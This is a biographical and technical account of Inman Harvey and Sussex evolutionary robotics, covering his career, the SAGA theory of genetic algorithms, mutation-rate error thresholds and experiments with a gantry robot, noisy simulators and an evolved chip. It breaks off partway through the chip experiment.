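# Inman Harvey (1948–2026) and evolutionary robotics at Sussex

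## From the import trade to a research career at Sussex

Inman Harvey (1948–2026) was a British researcher who helped found evolutionary robotics, the practice of producing robot control systems by artificial evolution instead of designing them by hand. He was also a leading figure in artificial life, the study of life and lifelike behaviour by building it in software, machines or chemistry. He came to both fields late. After a Cambridge degree in mathematics and philosophy, he went into the import trade, then enrolled at the University of Sussex in 1988, aged about forty. Sussex remained his academic home until he died. These dates come from the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2026) by Phil Husbands, who worked with him there from the early 1990s. Husbands writes that Harvey's doctoral thesis provided the theoretical basis for the robot experiments that the two of them ran with Dave Cliff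 and others in the 1990s.

In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) trace the field to developments in artificial neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots from simple links between sensing and acting, without a central model of the world. They also give a scientific motive for the field, which is that an evolved robot can serve as a minimal model of cognition, simple enough for a researcher to take apart and understand.

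### How a genetic algorithm steers a robot

The usual tool is a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols called its genotype. The program tests each candidate on a task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then breeds from the better scorers by joining pieces of two parents' strings and making a few random changes. The offspring form the next population, and the cycle repeats for many generations.

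A simple example is a small robot that has a wheel and a light sensor on each side and must turn toward a lamp. The neural network that controls it has four connections, and the genotype lists their strengths in this order: left sensor to left motor, left sensor to right motor, right sensor to left motor, right sensor to right motor. The sensor nearer the lamp reads 2 and the other reads 1. Each motor's speed is the sum of the sensor readings, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to that motor. The robot turns away from the faster wheel.

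| Candidate | Genotype | Lamp on the left (left/right motor) | Lamp on the right (left/right motor) | Fitness in ten trials, five per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0, 5, 1, 3 | 1/13: turns left | 2/11: turns left | 5 |
| Second parent | 4, 2, 5, 0 | 13/4: turns right | 14/2: turns right | 5 |
| Child | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 5/10: turns left | 10/5: turns right | 10 |

The first parent always turns left and the second always turns right, so each is correct half the time. The child takes its first two numbers from one parent and its last two from the other, and it turns toward the lamp wherever the lamp is. Its wiring is crossed, with each sensor driving the opposite wheel. The programmer chose the task, the score and the range of possible networks, but the crossed wiring came from selection. Most splices turn out less well than this one, and many offspring do worse than their parents,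 so the method needs a population and many rounds.

The networks that Harvey and his colleagues evolved were larger than this and often contained feedback loops, so a network's state depended partly on what the robot had sensed a moment before. Such networks are hard to design by hand, which was a major reason for evolving them.

### Bristol, Cambridge and Afghanistan

Harvey went to school in Bristol, where at seven he met Geoffrey Hinton, who would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks. Hinton told Husbands, for the University of Sussex obituary, that the teenage Harvey had suggested that the brain might spread one memory over many cells and use each cell to store many memories. Hinton said this idea "drove my research for the next 60 years."

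Hinton had given earlier versions of this account. In *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), an episode of the podcast Theory and Practice, he dated his introduction to neural networks and "holographic memories" to about 1966 and credited a very smart friend at school, whom he named as Harvey when the host asked. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he told Brooke Gladstone about the friend without naming him. Holograms had just come out, he said, and the friend was interested in the idea that a memory of one event involves neurons all over the brain. Each part of a hologram's plate similarly holds information about the whole scene, so a broken piece still shows all of it, only less sharply.

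These are Hinton's recollections of a conversation more than half a century old. In the two broadcasts he says only that his friend got him interested in a subject, but in the obituary he says the idea set the course of his working life. The core of the story is the same each time, and Hinton named Harvey in public four years before Harvey died, so he did not invent it as a kindness for the obituary. He does not present Harvey as the inventor of distributed memory. In the WNYC account, Harvey was a schoolboy who had come across an exciting idea and talked about it.

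Harvey himself did not follow it up for twenty years. He entered Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1966 with a scholarship to read mathematics, drifted toward philosophy, and graduated in 1969 in Mathematics and Moral Sciences, Cambridge's old name for philosophy. In the podcast, Hinton remembered him as a brilliant mathematician who "totally lost interest in it". He stayed another year for a postgraduate certificate in social anthropology, then travelled through South Asia and beyond. In 1973 he started an import-export business, trading mainly with Afghanistan.

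According to Husbands, Harvey ran this business for twenty years, which would take it to about 1993. If that is even roughly right, it overlapped with his master's degree, his doctoral research and some of the early work in evolutionary robotics that made his name. The publication list on his old web page begins in 1991 with a conference paper, *The Artificial Evolution of Behaviour*. By the end of 1993 he had written with Husbands on evolution as an alternative to designing robot controllers, and with Cliff and Husbands on evolving robots that steer by sight.

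According to Hinton, Harvey's interest in AI had returned in 1986, and the two friends disagreed for the next forty years about whether reinforcement learning was more promising than backpropagation, as Harvey thought. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each connection in a network would affect the error, and adjusts the connection accordingly. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward based on how well it did, and has to find out by trial which changes help. In the 2022 podcast, Hinton dismissed Alan Turing's early reinforcement view of learning, saying it "really doesn't scale very well", and pointed to the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold as proof of what gradient methods can do.

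A genetic algorithm is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but it also relies on a score that doesn't identify the source of an error. In the lamp example, the first parent gets a 5, with no indication of which of its four connections is at fault. Harvey's choice of method a few years later was at least consistent with the position he had taken against his friend.

### A school for people from elsewhere

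In 1988 he came to the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, known as COGS. It had grown out of a Cognitive Studies Programme that the philosopher Margaret Boden began at Sussex in 1974 with Max Clowes, who worked on computer vision, and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher with a background in physics. Around 1987 Boden turned the programme into a full school and became its first dean. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, the philosopher Andy Clark recalls a small group of philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists who used the concepts of programming as their common language. Boden's committee hired Clark in 1984 on condition that he learn to program.

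Harvey enrolled on the master's course in Knowledge Based Systems, named after programs that reason from facts and rules written down by people, then a dominant style of AI. It was a conversion course for graduates of other subjects. Pasha Parpia, who took it in 1986 after a doctorate in physics, remembers classes that ranged from the philosophy of mind to computer vision and language processing, and fellow students from many disciplines. Harvey, a forty-year-old importer with a background in mathematics, philosophy and some anthropology, would have stood out less there than in most computing departments. He later taught Non-Symbolic AI at Sussex, which is more or less the opposite of the approach the degree was named after.

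Harvey also benefited from arriving at COGS in the same year as Husbands, who had won a junior lectureship in AI after doctoral research at Edinburgh on evolutionary search algorithms, which by his account hardly anyone in Britain knew about. Boden, the dean, was an exception. Husbands recalls her walking into his office a few weeks after he started and asking him to explain the difference between two types of evolutionary algorithm, then making him do it again with every equation in plain English. As a teenager she had seen the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, small autonomous robots that responded to light, and she kept a strong interest in machines modelled on living things. Harvey had therefore joined one of the few British departments where someone could teach him about artificial evolution and the dean was interested in it.

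### Building the group

Harvey stayed on at COGS for a doctorate. His thesis, on the artificial evolution of adaptive behaviour, set out SAGA, his framework for long-term evolution. He then became a postdoctoral research fellow. The group that formed around this work took the name Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems (EASy), and Husbands remembers it growing fast once the robot experiments became well known.

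Five colleagues recur in this account. Husbands was the AI lecturer described above. Dave Cliff had completed his doctorate in COGS and joined its staff. Adrian Thompson was a doctoral student who applied evolution to electronic hardware. Nick Jakobi, also a doctoral student, worked on simulations good enough to evolve controllers that a real robot could use. Ezequiel Di Paolo completed a Sussex doctorate at the end of the 1990s and then joined the faculty. He and Husbands later wrote Harvey's obituary in the journal *Artificial Life*. The first four were Harvey's co-authors on a 1997 overview, *Evolutionary Robotics: the Sussex Approach*, whose title suggests that the group already saw itself as a school of thought.

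In 1996 COGS and the School of Biological Sciences formed the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics (CCNR). Harvey was a founding member, and Husbands was founding co-director, according to a biographical note at the bookseller Bookpath. The centre brought together people who evolved artificial nervous systems and people who studied real ones.

Much of Harvey's part in this was organising. He ran an informal discussion group called Alergic, for Artificial LifE Reading Group In Cogs. With Husbands he organised the Fourth European Conference on Artificial Life, held in Brighton from 28 to 31 July 1997, and they edited its proceedings for MIT Press. He joined the COGS faculty in 1999 and directed the EASy master's degree from 2000 to 2011. The degree already existed in September 1997, when Lionel Barnett wrote a dissertation for it about evolution where many mutations leave fitness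 unchanged. The subject was close to Harvey's own research, and he put the full text on his web page.

According to the same page, Harvey worked in 2001 and 2002 on a six-legged walking robot that could carry a person, for use in performance art. The project had money from the Wellcome Trust and support from COGS and Nottingham Trent University. The prototype measured 4.5 metres across and weighed 330 kilograms, about 100 kilograms too much, so it went to Nottingham in the summer of 2002 to be rebuilt in lighter materials.

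How many doctoral students he supervised is harder to say. Husbands writes of "many" who finished successfully, and gives no number. The list of papers that Harvey, in *Publications by Inman Harvey*, kept up to July 2024 does not separate students from colleagues, so it cannot settle the count, but it gives a fair idea of the range of work around him:

- Gabriela Ochoa wrote five papers with him in 1999 and 2000, mostly on error thresholds, the rate of mutation beyond which a population loses what it has already evolved.
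- Eduardo Izquierdo wrote another five between 2005 and 2008 on how an evolved network can learn, in some cases while the strengths of its connections stay fixed.
- James Dyke worked with him on Daisyworld, a model planet whose daisies keep its temperature steady without any of them aiming to.

Other joint papers deal with controlling kites for wind power and with springs whose stiffness a program can change. Alexandra Penn first appears as a co-author in 2004 and Nathaniel Virgo in 2007, and both published again with Harvey and others in 2023, on behaviour and the origin of organisms.

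### After 2011

Harvey retired in 2011. His later web page gave his position from January of that year as Visiting Senior Research Fellow in Informatics, the department that had succeeded COGS. He seems to have kept working much as before. His publication list has eleven journal pieces dated from 2013 to 2024, three of them commentaries on other people's articles, alongside a steady run of conference papers. According to his University of Sussex profile page, *Inman Harvey*, he also co-edited *The Horizons of Evolutionary Robotics*, a 2014 MIT Press collection, with Patricia Vargas, Di Paolo and Husbands.

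In 2015 the International Society for Artificial Life gave Harvey its Lifetime Achievement Award. His research interests continued to broaden. In 2018 he published on how Pacific islanders navigate by wave patterns, and gave a keynote with "Holograms" in its title at that year's Artificial Life conference. One of his last papers, Harvey (2024), discussed the motivations and societal risks of AI.

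He died suddenly on 5 June 2026. The Artificial Life conference met in Waterloo, Ontario, ten weeks later, and Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues (2026) dedicated its proceedings, *ALIFE 2026*, to his memory.

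## The doctoral thesis: evolution without a fixed goal

Researchers usually date Harvey's doctoral thesis, *The Artificial Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour*, to 1993. It starts from a mismatch between genetic algorithms and the job he wanted them to do. Most people used these algorithms for optimisation. They decided in advance which features of a design could vary, gave each feature a place on the genotype, and used the program to search for the best combination. A genotype of 100 binary symbols allows 2^100 designs, or about 10^30. No computer can try them all, but the number is fixed and the best design is among them.

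Someone who plans to keep giving a robot new tasks can't fix the space like this, because when they evolve a controller for the first task, they don't know how many parts the controller for the tenth will need. In *Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms*, Harvey (1992) wrote that the question then changes from where the optimum lies in the whole space to "From here, where can we move to that is better?" In *FAQ SAGA*, a page on his website, he also gives a practical reason for starting from an existing population. Complex machines would take too long to evolve from a random population for each project, so one would have to take the population evolved for one task and evolve it further for the next. SAGA, short for Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms, was his account of how a genetic algorithm must change to work this way.

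### Why genotypes should grow slowly

Harvey borrowed the idea of a fitness landscape from theoretical biology. Every possible genotype is a point on a map, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. The landscape's shape depends on epistasis, the extent to which one gene's effect depends on other genes. Without epistasis, a program can climb by improving each gene separately. When epistasis is at its maximum, changing one gene alters the contribution of every other, so neighbouring heights are unrelated and searching is no better than guessing. Artificial evolution is useful between these extremes.

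Even on a fairly smooth landscape, a long jump is guesswork. The theoretical biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin had shown that each successful long jump doubles the average wait for the next one, because about half of the candidates that would have beaten the old standard fail to beat the new one. The tenth improvement therefore takes, on average, 512 times as long as the first.

A genotype that gains many genes in one generation makes such a jump, because the new genes interact with the old ones in untried ways, whereas a single extra gene disturbs only the few genes linked to it. Harvey concluded that large increases in genotype length might succeed early on, when improvements are easy to find, but that lasting growth would come in small steps.

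He tested this on Kauffman's NK model, in which tables of random numbers determine how much each of N genes contributes to fitness, given its own value and the values of K others. The population had 100 genotypes, each with 16 genes at the start, and K was 2. Longer genotypes received a bonus about as strong as the rest of the selection. In one trial, a tenth of the offspring could lengthen by anything up to 50%. In the other, a genotype could gain only one gene at a time. Average length rose steadily in the second trial and hardly at all in the first, even though the first allowed much bigger gains. This is evidence that small steps are a better way to gain complexity when selection favours it, but not that selection does favour it, because Harvey supplied the bonus himself.

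The rule concerns disruption, and length is a proxy for it. The physicist Kristian Lindgren, who evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, doubled whole genotypes in one step without harm, because the doubling left the strategy unchanged. Later mutations refined it. Harvey discussed this case and answered that one could rewrite Lindgren's encoding so that length grew one step at a time.

Slow growth also let him keep the main theory of genetic algorithms, John Holland's Schema Theorem. A schema is the set of all genotypes that have the same values at certain places, and the theorem describes how schemata of above-average fitness spread. If genotypes can be any length, these sets are infinite and their average fitness has no clear meaning. If genotypes grow by only a gene or two at a time, one can treat the shorter ones as having the value "absent" at the new places, and the theorem holds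 again in the short term.

Because of this caution, a population can reach only designs connected to its starting point by an unbroken chain of workable ancestors, so it may never find some excellent designs.

### Evolving as a species

Every member of a later population with long genotypes descends from an earlier population with short ones, which occupied a tiny part of the larger genotype space. Harvey therefore expected the later population to be genetically converged, meaning that its members have nearly the same genotype. He called such a population a species because a cross between two members is likely to produce another fit member.

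*Genetic Convergence in a Species of Evolved Robot Control Architectures* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1993) describes a run in which fitness rose sharply after the population had largely converged. Users of genetic algorithms generally took convergence as a sign that a run was over, because they relied on crossover to do the searching, and crossing two near-identical parents produces little that is new. In this run, 60 genotypes were evolved for networks that had to steer a simulated robot with two light sensors to the centre of a round room and keep it there. After about 20 generations, pairs of genotypes already agreed on roughly 95% of their symbols, but scores were still low. Fitness rose sharply at around generation 30, then more slowly until the run ended after 77 generations. By then all 60 genotypes were identical at 224 of their 330 bits.

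In this run, then, most of the useful evolution happened after convergence, and mutation probably drove much of it. Harvey and his colleagues gave a geometric reason why a converged population need not get stuck. If two genotypes differ in five places, there are 120 shortest routes between them, one for each order in which the five changes can occur. If one route passes through a useless design, another may avoid it. This was a single run on a single task, so it did not test the step SAGA was meant for, adding a second task to a converged population.

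Harvey later went further, writing in *FAQ SAGA* that all genetic algorithms converge in this way, typically within ten generations. He thought people overlooked this because they also used "convergence" for the much later point at which fitness levels off.

A converged population needs a suitable method of selection. In the traditional method, candidates breed in proportion to their scores. If the scores are 100 and 101, the better candidate gets only 1% more offspring, and selection almost stops. If one early candidate scores ten times the average, its descendants soon outnumber the rest. In his thesis Harvey recommended tournaments or ranking instead. In a tournament of two, the program picks two candidates at random and breeds from the better one. With as many tournaments as candidates, each candidate enters two on average. The best wins every tournament it enters, so it leaves about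 two offspring, however small or large its lead. The experimenter therefore knows the selection pressure throughout the run.

Crossover needed more work to handle genotypes of different lengths. When all genotypes have the same length, the program can cut both parents at the same position. But if one parent is ABCDEF and the other has an extra gene, ABXCDEF, cutting both after the third letter and swapping the ends produces one child with two Cs, ABCCDEF, and one with none, ABXDEF.

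In *The SAGA Cross*, Harvey (1992) solved this by adapting an algorithm that finds what two strings have in common, a problem molecular biologists face when comparing genetic sequences. The program cuts the first parent anywhere and then tries every cut in the second. For each cut, it counts the letters that the two left-hand pieces share in the same order, does the same for the right-hand pieces, and adds the counts. In the example, a cut after the third letter of the second parent scores 5 (AB and DEF), while a cut after the fourth scores 6 (ABC and DEF), so the program chooses the fourth, and neither child loses or repeats a gene. For two genotypes of 1,000 characters, this took about a second on a workstation of the time. The method depends on convergence, because the best match between two unrelated strings would mean very little.

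### How much mutation a species can bear

If evolution depends this heavily on mutation, the mutation rate matters. Too little mutation leaves selection too little variation to act on, and too much destroys what the population has gained. The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster had worked out an upper limit on the mutation rate of self-copying molecules, and the same reasoning applies to a genetic algorithm.

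Suppose that the best genotype leaves σ offspring for every one that its competitors leave, and that each of its L loci, or places, mutates with probability m. An offspring is a perfect copy only if no locus mutates, which has probability (1−m)^L. The best genotype therefore persists only while

σ(1−m)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms gives L ln(1−m) > −ln σ. For small m, ln(1−m) is close to −m, so the condition becomes approximately

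mL < ln σ.

The left side, mL, is the average number of mutations per genotype, and the point where it reaches ln σ is the error threshold.

With L = 100 and σ = 2, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7 mutations per genotype. At m = 0.005, 61% of offspring are perfect copies, so the best genotype leaves 2 × 0.606 = 1.21 perfect copies and spreads. At m = 0.01, only 37% are perfect, so it leaves 0.73 and dwindles. Making selection four times as strong, by raising σ from 2 to 8, only triples the limit, to about 2.1.

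In *FAQ SAGA*, Harvey recommends a higher rate as a rule of thumb. For binary genotypes and tournaments of two, he suggests about one mutation per genotype, counting only the part that has any effect. The best candidate in such tournaments has a σ of about 2, so his rate is about 40% above the limit of 0.7. That limit is stricter than real runs require, because the derivation treats every mutation as fatal to the lineage, while many changes to a working gene do little or no harm. Harvey wrote that being out by a factor of two or three makes little difference, but that a factor of ten or more is "bad news".

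The formula and the rule both adjust for loci that have no effect, which Harvey called junk, by dividing by x, the fraction of loci that matter. Only xL loci can do damage, so the formula's limit rises to (ln σ)/x. In Harvey's example, 67 of 100 loci matter, so he recommends 1/0.67, or about 1.5, mutations per genotype, while the formula gives 0.69/0.67, or about 1.0. He called the junk "potentially useful" because drift there can open up new routes for evolution.

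The 1993 robot run was well inside the mutation limit. Harvey and colleagues used a steep form of ranking that gave the best genotype about 7.75 expected offspring. That would allow roughly two mutations per genotype, and they set the rate at 0.9.

For his own work Harvey usually used something simpler, the Microbial Genetic Algorithm, modelled loosely on the way living bacteria pass genes to one another. It repeats these steps:

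1. Pick two genotypes at random and score them.
2. Call the better one the winner and the other the loser.
3. At each locus, with a set probability, copy the winner's symbol over the loser's.
4. Mutate the loser and return both to the population.

Harvey boasted that he could write the microbial genetic algorithm in five lines of code, or even one. He wrote it up in 1996 but left that account unpublished, and gives 2001 and 2011 as the dates of the published references. Its tournaments are always between two individuals, so the selection pressure is known, and the winner is left unchanged. As long as scores are free of noise, the population can't lose its highest score through mutation, so a mutation rate above ln 2 is less dangerous than the derivation implies.

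Other researchers had suspected that the best mutation rate for making progress was close to the error threshold, though in principle it could lie far below it. Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton (1999) set out to test this explicitly in *Error Thresholds and their Relation to Optimal Mutation Rates*, and knew of no earlier study that had. Harvey and Hilary Buxton supervised Gabriela Ochoa's doctorate. In *Recombination and Error Thresholds in Finite Populations*, Ochoa and Harvey had already used genetic algorithms to reproduce results that biologists had derived for infinite populations.

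Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton (2000) tested the theory more fully in *Optimal Mutation Rates and Selection Pressure in Genetic Algorithms*, looking for thresholds on a simple artificial landscape and then in a real industrial problem. The thresholds and the best mutation rates were correlated, and both rose as selection became stronger, the direction ln σ predicts. Two problems are a small sample, but the industrial one is stronger evidence because nobody had built it to illustrate the theory.

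One mutation per genotype is a sensible starting point but not a law, and recombination complicates it. Harvey held that recombination modifies the balance between selection and mutation without changing the essential picture. But in *On Recombination and Optimal Mutation Rates*, Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton found that it changes the best strategy across a wide range of problems. Without recombination, it seemed best to start with a high mutation rate and lower it towards the end, whereas with recombination a constant low rate worked best and too high a rate could make performance worse.

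### The case against designing robots by hand

In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) explained why robots should be evolved rather than designed by hand. They mainly compared their approach with that of Rodney Brooks of MIT, who built behaviour-based robots in layers, debugging one simple behaviour before adding another on top. Harvey and his colleagues liked this step-by-step approach but thought it would soon become too hard for a human designer. They argued that the difficulty can grow with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Five modules form 10 pairs and 20 form 190, and modules can also affect each other through the robot's surroundings.

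They concluded that hand design was probably already near its limit for real robots doing useful things. This was too strong, because counting pairs gives only the worst case, and engineers keep large systems manageable by restricting which parts can interact. The group softened the claim slightly within a year. The 1992 paper has a section headed "Interesting robots are too difficult to design", but in the version by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, the heading has "may be" instead of "are". The three added that nobody should rule out manual design entirely.

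Brooks had himself proposed evolving robot programs with John Koza's genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by swapping pieces of code. Harvey and colleagues disagreed with him about what to evolve. They objected to the idea of the brain as a computer, and they also argued that evolution should work on the smallest possible parts, such as the nodes and connections of a network. A high-level language builds in its designer's ideas about which operations belong together. This closes off some routes for evolution and makes the fitness landscape more jagged, because changing one instruction can alter a great deal of behaviour. Harvey and colleagues also found it easier to justify adding noise throughout a network, which they thought smoothed the landscape.

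Cliff and colleagues later granted that Brooks's programs were functionally equivalent to their networks, so either method could produce the same controllers. Their remaining claim was about how easily evolution would find them. That claim is reasonable, but settling it would require comparing the two methods directly, and the 1992 experiments evolved only networks. The experiments did answer the worry that starting from such small parts would need enormous populations and many generations.

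The simulated robot was a cylinder with two driven wheels, whiskers and bumpers. Its genotype could specify any number of internal nodes, and the first genotypes had one or none. With 40 genotypes, 50 generations and about one mutated bit per genotype, the group evolved controllers that crossed open floor at full speed and turned away from obstacles. This took only 2,000 candidates, each scored several times. Robots in earlier generations had mostly sat still or bumped into things. But Brooks could already design a robot by hand that wandered around an office, so the experiments did not reach the level of complexity at which hand design was supposed to fail.

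Harvey and his colleagues proposed that evolution could replace design, provided that someone could find an objective measure of fitness for the behaviour. Such a measure was easy to find for these tasks. One score was the distance the robot travelled from its starting point, and another was the area enclosed by its path. Neither specified how the robot should move. In the round-room task, the score depended only on how close the robot stayed to the centre, and robots evolved to use their light sensors without any reward for doing so.

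Even so, some of the designer's work had moved from the controller to the score, where small changes mattered. When the group scored each controller by its average over several noisy runs, the average was good but the worst runs were very poor. When they scored it by its worst run instead, the worst and average results were much closer, and the controllers were far more reliable.

For more ambitious goals, we may not know what to score. Alastair Channon started from this problem in his Sussex master's dissertation, *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence* (Channon, 1996), which Harvey supervised. Channon argued that since we cannot specify what intelligence is, anyone hoping to evolve it should do without a fitness function, and he built a simple virtual world to try the idea.

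## Three experiments: a robot, a simulator and a chip

Harvey designed SAGA for populations that move on from one task to a harder one, and in 1994 his group reported trying this with a real robot. Their earlier robots had existed only in simulation, where the program calculated each light sensor's reading by following lines of sight to the surfaces they hit. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) explained in *Evolving Visually Guided Robots* that the computation this method needs rises steeply as the scene gets more complex. They decided to build equipment that would let a robot view a real scene instead.

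### A robot on a gantry

*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a cylindrical robot, 15 centimetres across, that hangs from the girder of a gantry over a small arena. Motors slide it in any horizontal direction. A camera points straight down at a mirror tilted at 45 degrees, and the mirror turns so that the camera always sees what lies ahead. One computer runs the neural network, a second processes the picture, and a third converts the network's commands into gantry movements that mimic those of a robot with a left and a right wheel. The equipment tracks the robot's position at all times so that a program can score each trial and return the robot to its starting point, but the network has no access to the position data.

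Each genotype had one part for the robot's vision and another for its network, so the two evolved together. The first part gave the size and position of three circular patches in the camera's picture, and the network received only the average brightness of each patch, on a scale from 0 to 15. The second part could vary in length and specified the network's internal units and the connections between them, which could form loops.

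The population was 30. Each controller had up to four trials of about 25 seconds, starting in different directions, and only its worst score counted. One generation took about an hour and a half.

The first task was to approach a long wall covered with a band of white paper. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The researchers then watched a random population, picked one robot that moved forward and changed its movement when the paper came into view, and filled the population with copies of it. Two runs from this start produced very good controllers in fewer than ten generations.

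This shortcut came from SAGA. Crossing two unrelated genotypes almost always produces a useless network, even when both show promise, so little happens in the early generations of a random population except that one promising candidate takes over. Choosing that candidate by eye saves time, but it means that a person made the first selection. The official score could not have been used to make it, because noise hid the differences between these early robots.

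Next, the group replaced the band with a strip of paper 22 centimetres wide and carried on from the twelfth generation of one of these runs. Six generations later they had a controller that could find the strip from random starting points, even when they moved the strip or swapped it for smaller or differently shaped targets. For comparison, they evolved another population from the same copies, using the narrow strip from the beginning. It took 15 generations, and its controllers did much worse on the broader tests.

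The 1993 simulation had not tested this step, and the result weakly favours Harvey's approach. The two-stage route took 18 generations, including the 12 spent on the wide target, so it saved no time, but it produced more general behaviour. Harvey and colleagues had only one run of each kind, so they called the comparison suggestive and did not claim statistical significance.

The best controller could also follow a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena, although it had evolved only with stationary targets. It turned on the spot until white filled one patch, drove straight ahead while the white stayed there, and turned again if the white moved out of the patch. A software error had switched off the touch sensors and left one of their input units producing random noise, which the evolved network used to turn. Other controllers depended on accidental features of the arena,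 and chased reflected spots of light along the walls.

For the last task, the group fixed a white triangle and a white rectangle of the same width and height to one wall. They rewarded robots for approaching the triangle and penalised them for going near the rectangle. Evolution started from the narrow-strip population and took about 15 more generations. The successful network used two patches, A and B. It drove the robot straight ahead when B was bright and A was dark, and turned it otherwise.

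An edge of the rectangle could satisfy this rule from a distance, but as the robot approached, the rectangle filled both patches and the robot swung away. The triangle also brightened A as the robot got closer, but the patches lined up with its outline in such a way that a slight turn darkened A again while B stayed bright, and the robot kept going. The network could therefore distinguish the two shapes by how the picture changed as the robot moved, without identifying either shape.

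The 1994 paper gives no success rate. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, reports Husbands's estimate that these controllers were about 80% reliable if the lighting was right. Controllers evolved in daylight worked poorly under artificial light at night, and vice versa. Testing one controller took about three minutes, so the light hardly changed during the test, and selection did not favour robots that could cope with a change. The group screened the gantry from daylight. Later they hung lamps above it that flashed at different frequencies, known at Sussex as the disco lights, and the old controllers failed completely.

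### How much noise a simulator needs

Simulation is faster than real trials, but Brooks had warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Researchers call this loss of performance the reality gap. In 1992, Husbands and Harvey proposed basing simulators on careful measurements and including realistic noise. They also thought extra noise might cover up the simulator's remaining errors.

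In their 1995 paper *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested these ideas on the Khepera, a round robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They modelled its motors and sensors mathematically and set the model's constants by measuring the real robot. In one task the robot had to cover ground in a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders, and in the other it had to approach a desk lamp. They evolved controllers in this simulation with no noise, with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They did five runs for each task at each noise level, 30 in all, and each run took an hour or less on a workstation.

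The researchers then ran the evolved controllers on the real robot and gave each one two marks out of ten. One was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and the other was for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it. The averages were as follows:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
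| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise scored best in every column. The marks were subjective and given by the people who had built the simulator, and each cell had only five runs. But the result does not depend on a single bad run. The lowest mark for matching reality was a 2, for a lamp-seeker evolved with double noise. Without that run, the group's average would still be only about 6.3, against 7.8 for measured noise.

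Two of the failures show why the noise level matters. One controller that evolved without noise toured the simulated arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the route and hit obstacles on the side where its network was blind. The lamp-seeker that scored 2 had the crossed wiring of the earlier lamp example. When it faced the lamp, both sensors were so dimly lit that only the simulator's exaggerated noise pushed their readings high enough to drive it forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

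Doubling the noise had therefore made matters worse, which counted against the simplest version of Husbands and Harvey's proposal. Jakobi worked out that controllers could evolve to rely on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. His solution was to change the simulation between trials. The programmer models only the few features of the world that the behaviour needs, and varies them slightly each time because the model will inevitably be somewhat inaccurate. Everything else varies so widely from trial to trial that no controller can score consistently well by relying on it. Jakobi called this a minimal simulation.

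He tested the idea on the gantry's triangle task, with a square in place of the rectangle and the disco lights on. In his simulation, a point on either white shape had a brightness of 14 or 15, and a point on the dark walls had anything from 0 to 13. How the values varied within these ranges changed from trial to trial, and points on the floor or ceiling could take any value. A run of nearly 6,000 generations took about 12 hours on a workstation, whereas the same trials on the gantry would have taken more than three years. The resulting controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials on the real robot, and one of the five failures happened while Jakobi was blocking the light as he polished the gantry's rails.

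This is a large improvement on 80% reliability in steady light, but not all of it came from the simulation. Jakobi had started with the type of network used in 1994, and repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. He then changed the networks, the way genotypes encoded them and the genetic algorithm. Also, all 195 successes came from one controller. In a separate experiment, a Khepera had to remember which side a light had come from and turn that way at the next junction. It succeeded in all 60 trials.

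### A circuit without a clock

Adrian Thompson, by contrast, did without a simulator, even for electronics. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995), published a year before Thompson's best-known result, that evolution could drop many of the simplifying rules that human designers need to keep circuits manageable, such as using a clock to keep all the parts of a digital circuit in step.

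*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by changing the contents of its memory. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its neighbours. The genotype was the 1,800 bits that configured the cells. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second.

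The task would be easy with a clock or a few external components, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so the cells had to measure times far longer than their own delays. Many people told him it would not work.

The population had 50 genotypes. Thompson set the mutation rate at 2.7 bits per genotype, using Harvey's theory and a little experimentation. Each circuit received ten half-second tones, and its score depended on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score.

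The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

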